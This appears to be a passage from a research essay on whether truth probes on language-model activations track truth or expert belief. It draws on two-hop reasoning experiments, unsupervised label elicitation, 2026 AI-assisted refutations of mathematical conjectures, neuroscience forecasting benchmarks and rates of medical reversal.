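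Models may also weigh the documents they combine. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that other training data supported than from sources it contradicted. A model that does this on a large scale could form a better estimate than any writer who had seen only some of the documents, which would give it grounds for an M that differs from S.

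The disguised cities do not produce such a difference. Anyone with the distances and a map could find Paris in a few minutes, and a writer who had never seen the distances would be unable to do so only because the researchers had kept them private.

### Two-step inference without written reasoning

When the truth of a statement follows from two separately learned facts, a probe can detect it only if the model combines those facts while processing the statement, without writing out intermediate steps. Experiments on whether models can do this have produced very different results.

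Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 trios of two people and a city. In one of them, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts for all the trios and on worked two-step questions for 450 of them. They then asked two-step questions about the other 243, such as where Russ's spouse was born. The models had learned the separate facts and usually answered correctly when they could write out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

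The same models could sometimes combine facts. Llama 3 8B had some success when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. It also did better when one of the two facts came from its original training. For instance, Balesni and colleagues trained it on the fact that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. It answered about 20% of such questions directly, although it could recall about 65% of the real-world facts involved.

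Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on a small eight-layer network trained from scratch on invented facts. Suppose the network has learned that A leads to B and that B leads to C. To get from A to C, its lower layers must find B, and its upper layers must then look up what B leads to. But when the network learns "B leads to C" as a single fact, the lower layers already find C and the upper layers only have to output it, so the upper layers are never trained to do the second lookup. The network succeeded on new combinations only if the second fact had served as a second step in training. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) also reports that a fact is usable in a given position only if it appeared there in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues largely removed the problem by running the activations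 through the same layers twice.

The largest recent models do much better. On questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of those with two steps and 34% of those with three without written reasoning, compared with about 10% and 4% for GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra can do better still. It was right every time when asked which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. Astra's looped design, which reuses layers, may be part of the reason.

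But probe studies need access to a model's activations, and outside researchers have that only for open models, which are often small. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, on nearly the simplest possible two-step question. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. This makes experiments on vintage models such as talkie less promising, since talkie was trained on only about a quarter as much text.

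A researcher also has to make sure the model could not have memorized the combined answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might get this right just because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together. Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared in the same training text. This is probably the closest existing filter for conclusions that no author has stated.

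Asking the model directly would show which conclusions it can reach without writing out its reasoning, but could miss some that it represents but does not output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse is, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. A probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than the models' own probabilities did, with an average relative advantage of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in any of its 1,000 answers. These were published facts, so the probe could have been reading a source variable, but the result shows that a wrong answer does not prove the model lacks the right one.

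How much work an answer takes determines what each kind of case can separate.

| Conclusion | What the best-informed writer would need | What the case separates truth from |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh eight-digit sum | A few seconds | Stated text |
| The identity of City 50337 | The distances and a map | Stated text |
| A two-step question about public facts | An encyclopedia | Stated text |
| A consequence of findings in two distant fields | Months of research | Stated text and expert belief at the cutoff |

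### Burns's test by confidence

The last row is where a test that Collin Burns proposed in his 2022 essay would apply. He imagined a model well beyond human level that contains two signals resembling truth, one for what a human would say and one for what the model itself takes to be true. A researcher has found both but doesn't know which is which. The test tells them apart by their confidence:

1. Choose questions that the model can settle but on which people have no opinion.
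2. Read both signals on each question.
3. The signal for human opinion should stay around 50%, since a human would not know. The signal for the model's own estimate should be close to 0% or 100%.

Since Burns expected only a few such signals, one or two comparisons like this might be enough, and they need no labels. People can be confident and wrong, and both signals would then show confidence. Burns answered that the experimenter can choose questions on which people have no view.

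The test is sound if S is 0.5 whenever experts don't know. But "what the expert would say" is ambiguous when the expert would say nothing. Let p⁺ be a signal's reading for a statement and p⁻ its reading for the negation.

| What the signal represents | p⁺ | p⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate, after working out that the statement is true | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| The model's estimate, when it cannot work out the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
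| The answer of an expert who has to guess | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether an expert would assert the statement | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The answer of an expert with a hunch | 0.7 | 0.3 |

An expert who doesn't know whether a statement is true would assert neither it nor its negation, so a signal for expert assertion should be low for both. A researcher who measures the signal only for the statement would see a confident "false" and could mistake it for a signal for truth. Measuring it for the negation too avoids this mistake, because estimates of truth for the two should add up to about 1.

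People who don't know the answer to a question usually don't write about it, so most training text that answers the question comes from people who think they know. A model that predicts the answer in a text, assuming the text contains one, may therefore assign one answer a high probability even when most experts would say they don't know.

A probe can also give confident readings without any grounds, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's two-way probes did for statements about invented places. Contrast-consistent search makes this more likely because its formula penalizes readings near 0.5. Training such a probe on the hard questions would push it toward confident readings whether or not the model had worked out the answers. A researcher should instead fit the probe on ordinary questions, leave it unchanged, and compare its confidence on new questions the model can work out with its confidence on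 similar ones that neither the model nor anyone else can. If the average gap between p⁺ and p⁻ is 0.8 on the answerable questions and 0.75 on the unanswerable ones, the probe's confidence barely depends on whether the model can work out the answer.

Finally, a confident signal can still be wrong. To check that it is usually right, the experimenter needs to know the answers to questions that people are supposed to be unable to settle. One way to do this is to start with an answer and construct a question that hides it. For example, a researcher could multiply two 60-digit prime numbers and ask whether the smaller one ends in 7. A writer who sees only the product has no practical way to find out, but neither does the model. The test needs questions that are easy for the model, hard for people, and checkable by the experimenter, and few kinds of question meet all three conditions.

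### A task on which models outperform human judges

Guessing an author's gender from a piece of writing is fairly close to a case where no author has stated the answer. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues paired blog posts by a man and a woman and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the guesses could be checked. Five people hired to judge the pairs were right on only 60% of the test pairs and 54% of the pairs meant for prompting the model. A model that learned from the second set of answers would see almost as many wrong labels as right ones.

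Wen and colleagues, who include Burns, instead had the model produce its own labels through a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

To calculate P(D), the method hides each label in turn, shows the model all the other labeled examples, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. P(D) is high when the labels follow one pattern that the model can recognize. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labeling post A as more likely than post B to be the man's, and also the reverse. α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

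The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score. To help it recover from bad initial labels, it also sometimes keeps changes that lower the score, but less often as the search goes on. In a test on TruthfulQA with all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

On the blog posts, training on the method's labels gave 80% accuracy, the same as training on the true answers and 20 points above the human judges. The method therefore did more than recover what a typical reader would say. This is the best evidence so far that a method without human labels can judge more accurately than the people who would otherwise supply them.

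The blog result is weaker evidence for distinguishing truth from expert belief. The judges were not specialists, and a linguist with word statistics for thousands of blogs might do much better. More importantly, each blogger knew the answer and had stated it. Many people mention their gender in training text, so a model could learn the pattern by predicting what authors say about themselves. The blog collection is also a widely used public dataset, and the model may have seen parts of it with the answers attached. A source variable for authors would therefore do as well here as a truth variable. The method also matched training on correct labels on school mathematics and TruthfulQA, but those results have the same limitation because experts know the answers.

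The method also works only for patterns that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The idea of a good poem doesn't suggest this rule, and the method did no better than chance. If expert belief stands out more than the conclusions the model could work out, a search for coherent labels will probably find expert belief, which is just as coherent.

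Nobody appears to have applied Burns's test to this task. One could apply a probe trained on ordinary facts to statements such as "a man wrote the first post", using pairs that people find hard. The probe's output should stay near 0.5 if it tracks readers' opinions, but if it tracks the model's estimate, it should be more confident and right about as often as that confidence implies. The test would at least separate the model's estimate from what human readers think.

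### When the model writes out its reasoning

Conclusions that would take an expert months to reach usually need more steps than a model can carry out while reading one statement, so current models reach them by writing out long reasoning first. But once the model has written "therefore the statement is true", the activations that follow also reflect that sentence. As in Slocum and colleagues' test with persuasive prompts, a high reading may show only that the text has endorsed the conclusion. The model's own text now states the answer, so the case no longer meets the condition that no author has stated it.

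M also depends on when it is measured. Before the model reasons, it may have no better idea than the expert, in which case M equals S and the probe's reading is uninformative. After the model reasons, M may differ from S, but the text in the model's context then differs from S too.

One option is to read the model's activations partway through its reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues cite work by Boppana and others in which the final answer could be decoded from activations much earlier than a reader could infer it from the written reasoning. Such an early reading is not a copy of a written conclusion, but it could still be a first guess that the model goes on to justify. Baherwani and colleagues also caution that a model may not use the information their probes can decode.

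A researcher could also take a correct argument and reverse only its last sentence, so that it endorses the wrong conclusion. If the probe's output follows the last sentence, the probe is tracking what the text states. If the output still matches the argument, the model is probably evaluating the steps. The second result would be better evidence for a truth variable when the argument is new and difficult, because a competent reader would also reject the false ending of an easy argument.

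Another approach gives the model more room to compute without letting it state anything. Placing the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% in the two-step tests and from 18% to 34% in the three-step tests, although the numbers carry no information about the question. A probe could read the activations after the numbers, before any text mentions a conclusion. But on four-step questions every model in those tests remained at or near chance, so the method falls far short of replacing a derivation that fills several pages.

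## Conclusions a model can derive where experts expected the opposite

When a model works out that a claim is false although informed writers accept it, S is near 1 while T and M are near 0, so a truth variable and a source variable give opposite readings. In 2026, AI models refuted three famous mathematical claims, but only one was a claim that experts had clearly expected to be true.

### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

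In 1946, Paul Erdős studied how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* such pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the count stays below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by constructing arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart, for one fixed ε > 0. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*). In their worked example, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but this is enough to disprove the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed ε above zero.

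The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + b√−1, where *a* and *b* are integers. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, increasing the complexity as the set of points grew. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people had little reason to try this because any single fixed system gives about the same count as Erdős's grid.

Noga Alon calls the conjecture the common belief in the field. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture, and he believes most people shared his confidence in it. Both wrote after the disproof, so hindsight may have affected their accounts. The older record mostly supports them. Erdős repeated the conjecture for decades, although the prize he offered from 1982 was for a proof or a disproof. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample, so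 opinion was not unanimous, and S was probably around 0.9.

Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right group of experts would have found a counterexample about as quickly if they had looked for one. The case still works as a test, because the best-informed writer answers from existing beliefs, without new research.

Arul Shankar read the model's reasoning and found that the model devoted a significant majority of it to trying to construct a counterexample. A model that fully shared the experts' belief could sensibly have done the same, so this does not establish that M was below S from the start. Suppose the model gave the conjecture a 90% chance of being true. Suppose also that a given effort would find a proof 1% of the time if the conjecture is true, and a counterexample 20% of the time if it is false. Looking for a proof then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%, and looking for a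 counterexample with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%.

### Two refutations that divided experts, and a proof they expected

A polynomial map in three dimensions takes three numbers and returns three numbers, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map can be reversed nearby. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a question Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be reversed as a whole by another polynomial map.

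In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It also disproves the conjecture in all higher dimensions. With u = 1 + xy, the map is

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the three points (−1, 3/2, 13/2), (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this with school algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Finding the counterexample was much harder. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to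 succeed.

The counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture pleasantly surprised Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026), he later reached essentially the same map by hand, choosing the simplest option at each step, but he took his starting point from the known counterexample.

Experts had not agreed that the conjecture was true in three or more dimensions. Truong's *Some approaches toward the Jacobian conjecture* (2015) says it was "not universally believed" there and cites a 1997 conference at which most participants voted it false. A book from the same year, quoted on the Harvard Mathematics Department's page *Keller Jacobian Conjecture*, says that people widely believed the two-dimensional version but suspected that the conjecture fails in higher dimensions. Van den Essen's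 *The Amazing Image Conjecture* (2010) adds the words "if true at all". A signal for expert opinion might therefore have already leaned toward the right answer. Experts mostly accepted the two-dimensional version, but it is still open, so nobody can score a probe on it.

The third result concerns operators, which are linear rules for transforming the vectors in a space. An invariant subspace is a smaller, nonzero part of the space that the operator maps into itself. Every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space of at least two dimensions has one. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional setting, has an invariant subspace that is closed (contains all its limit points). In December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer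 is no.

The proof also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) expanded the definitions in the Lean statement to check this, and found that they describe the Hilbert space problem as mathematicians understand it. The proof also passed three separate checking programs.

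It is harder to say what experts had expected. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, but withdrew it after a gap was found within days. Per Enflo posted another in May 2023, which Brownlowe (2023) covered two weeks later in *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* These announcements show what a few specialists believed, but not what the rest did. There was also some reason to expect a counterexample here, because Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s.

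The date chosen for S also matters, because a specialist who knew of a related OpenAI result from October 2026 might already have become more doubtful than one writing in September. That result concerned a weaker kind of counterexample, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that Claude read part of it nine days before completing the proof.

In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis gives the tightest possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can vary. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean code to verify the proof. Most number theorists had long expected the hypothesis to be true, so a proof of it is not a case where truth and expert belief diverge.

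| Statement | Is it true? | What experts expected | Does it set truth against expert belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | No | True | Yes |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | No | Divided | Weakly at best |
| Jacobian conjecture, two dimensions | Unknown | True | Not yet usable |
| Every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace | No | Unclear | Weakly at best |
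| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, by the proof announced in November 2026 | True | No |

### When the answer key is wrong

Smaller disagreements can turn up when researchers grade a test and find that the model's answer is right and the human-written answer key is wrong. These cases are weaker tests than those where truth conflicts with expert belief, because the wrong answer is one person's slip. A second expert who repeated the calculation carefully would probably agree with the model. Also, if nobody has published the faulty solution, the model can't have learned to predict it.

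Wrong keys matter more because they corrupt the experimenter's record of T. As with any mislabeled test set, a probe that reproduces the key then scores higher than a perfect truth probe. Rechecking only the problems where the model and the key disagree doesn't fully solve this, because any mistake they share stays in the key.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experimental science could supply many more cases than mathematics, because specialists often mispredict the results of studies. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in 2024, tested this in neuroscience. Each of its 200 hand-made items pairs a real abstract with a copy whose result was changed. A language model's choice was whichever version it assigned the higher probability as text. The models chose the real abstract about 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists.

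The difficulty of items for the models correlated only weakly with their difficulty for the neuroscientists (about 0.15), so the models must have been right on many items that the neuroscientists got wrong. Those are the items that matter here, but the main results are averages over all items, and the study did not test whether a truth probe works on them.

Even that subset would need care, because the neuroscientists answered individually and a pooled forecast might have been much better. The answer counted as right was also the one in the published abstract, which a later study may contradict. A model that assigns a higher probability to the real abstract may be predicting what authors report, which is closer to a source variable for later writers than to a truth variable.

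A newer benchmark takes its answers from measurements. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built about 96,000 forecasting problems from data on drugs, gene editing and human genetics. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces a certain gene's activity in one cancer cell line. The model receives up to 16 related results and gives a probability that the hypothesis is supported.

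| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Ranking of supported above unsupported hypotheses (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not significantly better than 0.25 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not significantly better than 0.25 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.177 | 0.820 |

The best forecaster, Ibis0, is an open 30-billion-parameter model that Igoe and colleagues trained on the outcomes of such experiments. Its classifier version computes a single number from the activations at the final token, much as a probe does. When they trained it on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed fairly realistic, but it became much worse at ranking the hypotheses. A probe fitted to facts about cities may transfer even less well to unresolved scientific questions.

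These scores compare models with each other, not with biologists, so they can't identify hypotheses on which specialists were wrong. Biologists did rank how relevant each kind of evidence should be, and all the models gave less weight than the ranking implies to experiments with different drugs that work the same way. Igoe and colleagues treat the ranking as the standard. A researcher could use such a disagreement to test truth against expert belief only after showing from the outcomes that the models' weighting was better.

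### Reading a probe before and after the argument

For now, the unit distance conjecture is the best starting point for a probe experiment. A researcher would take an open model whose training text ends before May 2026 and proceed as follows:

1. Fit a truth probe to settled statements, including theorems. Half of the theorems should assert that something exists and half that nothing of the kind exists. All three refutations of 2026 were counterexamples, so a probe that simply favored "there exists" would score well.
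2. Before the model does any reasoning, read the probe on the conjecture and on its negation. Estimate S from the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" in a survey article describing what specialists expect.
3. Ask the model many times to prove or disprove the conjecture, without indicating which.
4. When an attempt finds the argument, cut the text just before it first states the conclusion. Add the conjecture and read the probe again.
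5. Estimate S again at that point, using a survey article dated before the disproof.

The neutral wording in the third step matters because "look for a counterexample" is a large hint. Gowers observes that the hint gives one bit of information to someone with no opinion about the conjecture, and more to someone who believed it. A reader who thought there was only a 5% chance that a counterexample existed would gain −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits.

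Asking the model directly what experts used to believe can fail. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. This suggests that the result was missing from Claude's training text, as the experiment requires.

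The researcher should also repeat the last two steps with attempts that argue for the same conclusion but contain an error. The readings for the conjecture should then depend on what the probe tracks.

| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After the correct argument | After a flawed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What specialists believed at the cutoff | High | High | High |
| The model's own estimate | Probably high | Low | High, if the model detects the error |
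| What a specialist would conclude from the text so far | High | Low | High, if the specialist would detect the error |
| Whatever the text argues for | High | Low | Low |

The experiment could therefore rule out the first row, and the flawed arguments could rule out the last row, which is the usual problem with written reasoning. But the experiment can't separate the two middle rows, because a correct proof persuades both specialists and the model. Only a reading taken before the argument appears in the text could separate them, and the model may not have worked anything out yet at that point.

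Probe readings taken before the model does any reasoning could still be informative over a large set of conjectures. The researcher would use the formula for forecasts to test whether the probe predicts which conjectures later turn out to be false better than expert opinion alone does. The Riemann hypothesis is a useful control, because a probe that gives low readings to every famous conjecture would look impressive on the unit distance conjecture but fail on the Riemann hypothesis.

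### Few cases, closed weights and later training text

One clean case shifts the odds by a factor of only 4 at the rates assumed earlier. Soon after the unit distance disproof, four mathematicians drew on it to disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which says that any large set of numbers has either very many different sums or very many different products. A model that can find one argument is more likely to find the other, so this second case adds less evidence than an independent one would.

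The models that made these discoveries also have closed weights, so only their developers can read the activations. Other models can repeat some of the work. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and independently reached the central structure of the unit distance argument. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) concludes that this public model, released before the human disproof, could have disproved the conjecture by itself. But outside researchers can't read these models' activations either.

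If an open model can't find an argument, a researcher can give it one with the conclusion removed. The nine mathematicians' proof is only a few pages long, but following it requires graduate-level number theory. The Jacobian map is much easier to check, yet when models were given it in July 2026 without web access, some confirmed it and others answered incorrectly that the determinant was not constant. A researcher would need to check that the chosen model can follow the argument before drawing conclusions from its probe readings. Supplying the argument also prevents the researcher from observing the model's estimate while it is still working out the answer.

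Waiting for stronger open models creates another problem, because their training text will include the results. Even if a model's main training data ends before a result was published, its post-training data can be later and may include it. Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training data runs up to the month of the unit distance disproof.

A researcher can avoid this by recording probe readings on open conjectures now, polling specialists at the same time, and waiting for the answers. The sample would probably overrepresent false conjectures at first, because Gowers and Thomas Bloom both suggest that current AI is better suited to finding counterexamples than to proofs that need a major new idea. The two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture is an obvious candidate, but it would need a fresh poll because the three-dimensional counterexample may well have changed what specialists expect.

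## Errors that experts still hold

Some claims that today's experts accept are probably false. For such a claim, T is 0 and S is near 1, so it would be an excellent divergence case if anyone could identify it. Either of two obstacles may prevent an experimenter from using it.

The training text may contain no evidence of the error. In that case, the model is trained on the same evidence that led experts to accept the claim, and M equals S. The belief that Mercury rotates once every 88 days was such an error in 1930, as is any mistake that all writers share and no measurement contradicts.

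Alternatively, the text may contain no statement that the experts are wrong but still contain good grounds for doubt, spread over papers that no expert has read together. M then falls well below S. The model is right, but a researcher who sees a low probe reading cannot tell whether the model is right or whether the model or the probe has made a mistake.

A later discovery can show whether the experts were wrong. A probe reading saved before the discovery then becomes a useful result, but only if the evidence was already available when the researcher took the reading. Otherwise, the reading still can't show whether the probe tracks truth or expert belief, because M and S were equal at the time.

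### Why such errors probably exist

The best-known argument comes from the history of science. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed a dozen theories that were successful in their day but relied on things that, as far as anyone can now tell, do not exist. They include the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the caloric theory of heat and the optical aether. Some had passed demanding tests. Siméon Poisson objected that Augustin Fresnel's aether theory implied a bright spot at the center of a circular disc's shadow, but experimenters then found the spot. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell remarked that the aether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

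If past theories could succeed and still be false, today's may be false too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction. It is older than Laudan's paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes a version that Leo Tolstoy published in 1893.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave the argument a new form in 2006. *What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) describes it as combining the historical argument with underdetermination, the problem that the same evidence can fit more than one theory. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory without thinking of a serious alternative that the evidence supported equally well, and that scientists today are probably in the same position.

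Unconceived alternatives would be especially hard to test with a probe. Because no text states the right theory, a researcher cannot use it as the rival in a balanced pair and has to use the bare negation of the accepted claim. A model might still represent the accepted claim as doubtful because some of the claim's predictions have failed, even if the model represents no alternative theory.

Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories in mature sciences are at least approximately true, have several replies. Stathis Psillos objects that many of Laudan's examples come from immature sciences. Laudan had anticipated this objection and complained that realists generally define a mature science as one in which new theories preserve the old ones as limiting cases, which makes the objection true by definition.

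A better reply is that the parts of a theory responsible for its success tend to survive. Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappear in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, although physicists now explain them with fields instead of an aether. *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) goes further and argues that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing.

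A wrong theory can also make a correct prediction by coincidence. Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, examines Paul Drude's 1900 theory, which treated the electrons in a metal as an ordinary gas. The theory correctly predicted how a metal's ability to conduct heat relates to its ability to conduct electricity, but only because its large errors about the electrons' speed and heat capacity nearly cancelled.

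Laudan's list might also be unrepresentative. The Oxford Philosophical Society (2021) describes a count of 40 past theories, of which scientists still accept 29, have abandoned 6 and are debating 5. This is decent evidence against the idea that most successful theories end up abandoned. It is weaker evidence against hidden errors, because the 29 would include any mistakes that scientists have not yet noticed.

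A probe experiment requires only that some accepted claims be false, which realists can grant. But their replies affect how a researcher should label test statements. "Light travels through an aether" is false, while Fresnel's equations still hold, so "Fresnel's theory is true" has no clear value of T. Narrow factual claims are much safer to label.

### Truths that nobody can know

Some truths would never be scored, no matter how long a researcher waited. The logician Frederic Fitch published the argument for this in 1963. He had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church.

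Suppose that a certain oak had an even number of leaves at noon on 1 May 1900, and that nobody ever finds this out. Then the following sentence is true: "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was." Write it as p ∧ ¬Kp, where K means "somebody knows at some time that". Now suppose that someone knows the whole sentence:

1. That person knows both halves, so somebody knows that the number was even (Kp).
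2. People can know only what is true, so the second half is true and nobody ever knows that the number was even (¬Kp).
3. These contradict each other, so nobody can know the sentence.

If there is a truth that nobody ever learns, there is also a truth that nobody could learn. No expert could knowingly assert it, and no experimenter could use it as a test case. A model could still assign it a probability, because estimating doesn't require knowing, but nobody could score the estimate.

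This causes trouble for theories that define truth by ideal inquiry, such as Peirce's. Hilary Putnam once similarly held that truth is what people would believe in ideal circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) lists both among the views that arguably imply that every truth is knowable. By Fitch's argument, if every truth is knowable, then each truth is actually known by somebody at some time, which is absurd.

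Defenders of such theories have several ways out, none of them generally accepted:

- Neil Tennant limits the principle to statements that someone could know without contradiction. Michael Dummett limits it to basic statements, which excludes "p, and nobody knows that p" because it is a compound.
- Dorothy Edgington suggests that an inquirer in a different possible situation could know that p is true in ours and that nobody here knows it. Timothy Williamson objects that it is unclear how such an inquirer could have thoughts about our situation in particular.
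- Others give up the rule that "not not p" implies p. They then avoid the conclusion that somebody knows every truth, but still have to accept that no truth is unknown.

Fitch's argument does not imply that any scientific question is unanswerable. The sentence about the oak is unknowable because of its logical form, although somebody could have counted the leaves. The argument also does not refute ideal inquiry as an account of ordinary claims, such as the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure.

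It is also easy to be too pessimistic about which questions will stay open. In 1823, Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas were almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the coloring matter of blood. Forty years later, chemists had isolated and analyzed this substance, hemoglobin.

### How often trials overturn medical practice

Medicine has the best measured rates of expert error, because researchers sometimes run trials of treatments that doctors already use. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed ten years of original articles in one leading journal and counted a reversal whenever a study found an established practice no better than a lesser one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, did the same on a larger scale. One trial they found contradicted the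 use of wearable activity trackers for weight loss, because people with access to them lost less weight than people without. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer journals.

| Study | Journals and years | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
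| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Some of these verdicts are more secure than others. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals in the second row. For the other 187, the review was inconclusive or there was none. (Tayebi Arasteh's study of clinical evidence probably took its reversals from this list.)

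None of these shares is the error rate for medicine as a whole, because researchers do not pick practices at random to test. Trials of established practices probably concentrate on the doubtful ones. Nobody runs a trial of setting broken legs, for example, and a reviewer of the paper by Herrera-Perez and colleagues remarked that there is no point in running trials of something already proven.

Trials that test only doubtful practices can greatly overstate how often medical practices fail. Suppose that doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 50 are in doubt. If 40% of the doubtful practices and 1% of the others do not work, about 30 fail in total, or 3%. The reversal rate in trials of only the doubtful practices would still be 40%.

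The bias could also run the other way for practices that nobody has studied properly. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis said in an interview (Ipaktchian, 2012) that doctors had adopted many practices long ago on thin evidence or none. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) cites a survey of systematic reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of interventions. The error rate among accepted medical claims is therefore very uncertain.

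A reversal is not always an expert error either. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if doctors used it at all outside trials. The best-informed writer may already have doubted many of these practices, and such doubt is often why someone ran the trial. S might then have been 0.6 instead of 0.95, so a researcher would have to measure S separately.

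### What a probe's warning would be worth

Suppose that 3% of accepted claims are false, and that a truth probe flags 60% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones by giving them a low reading. The probability that a flagged claim is false is

(0.03 × 0.60) / (0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.0665 ≈ 27%.

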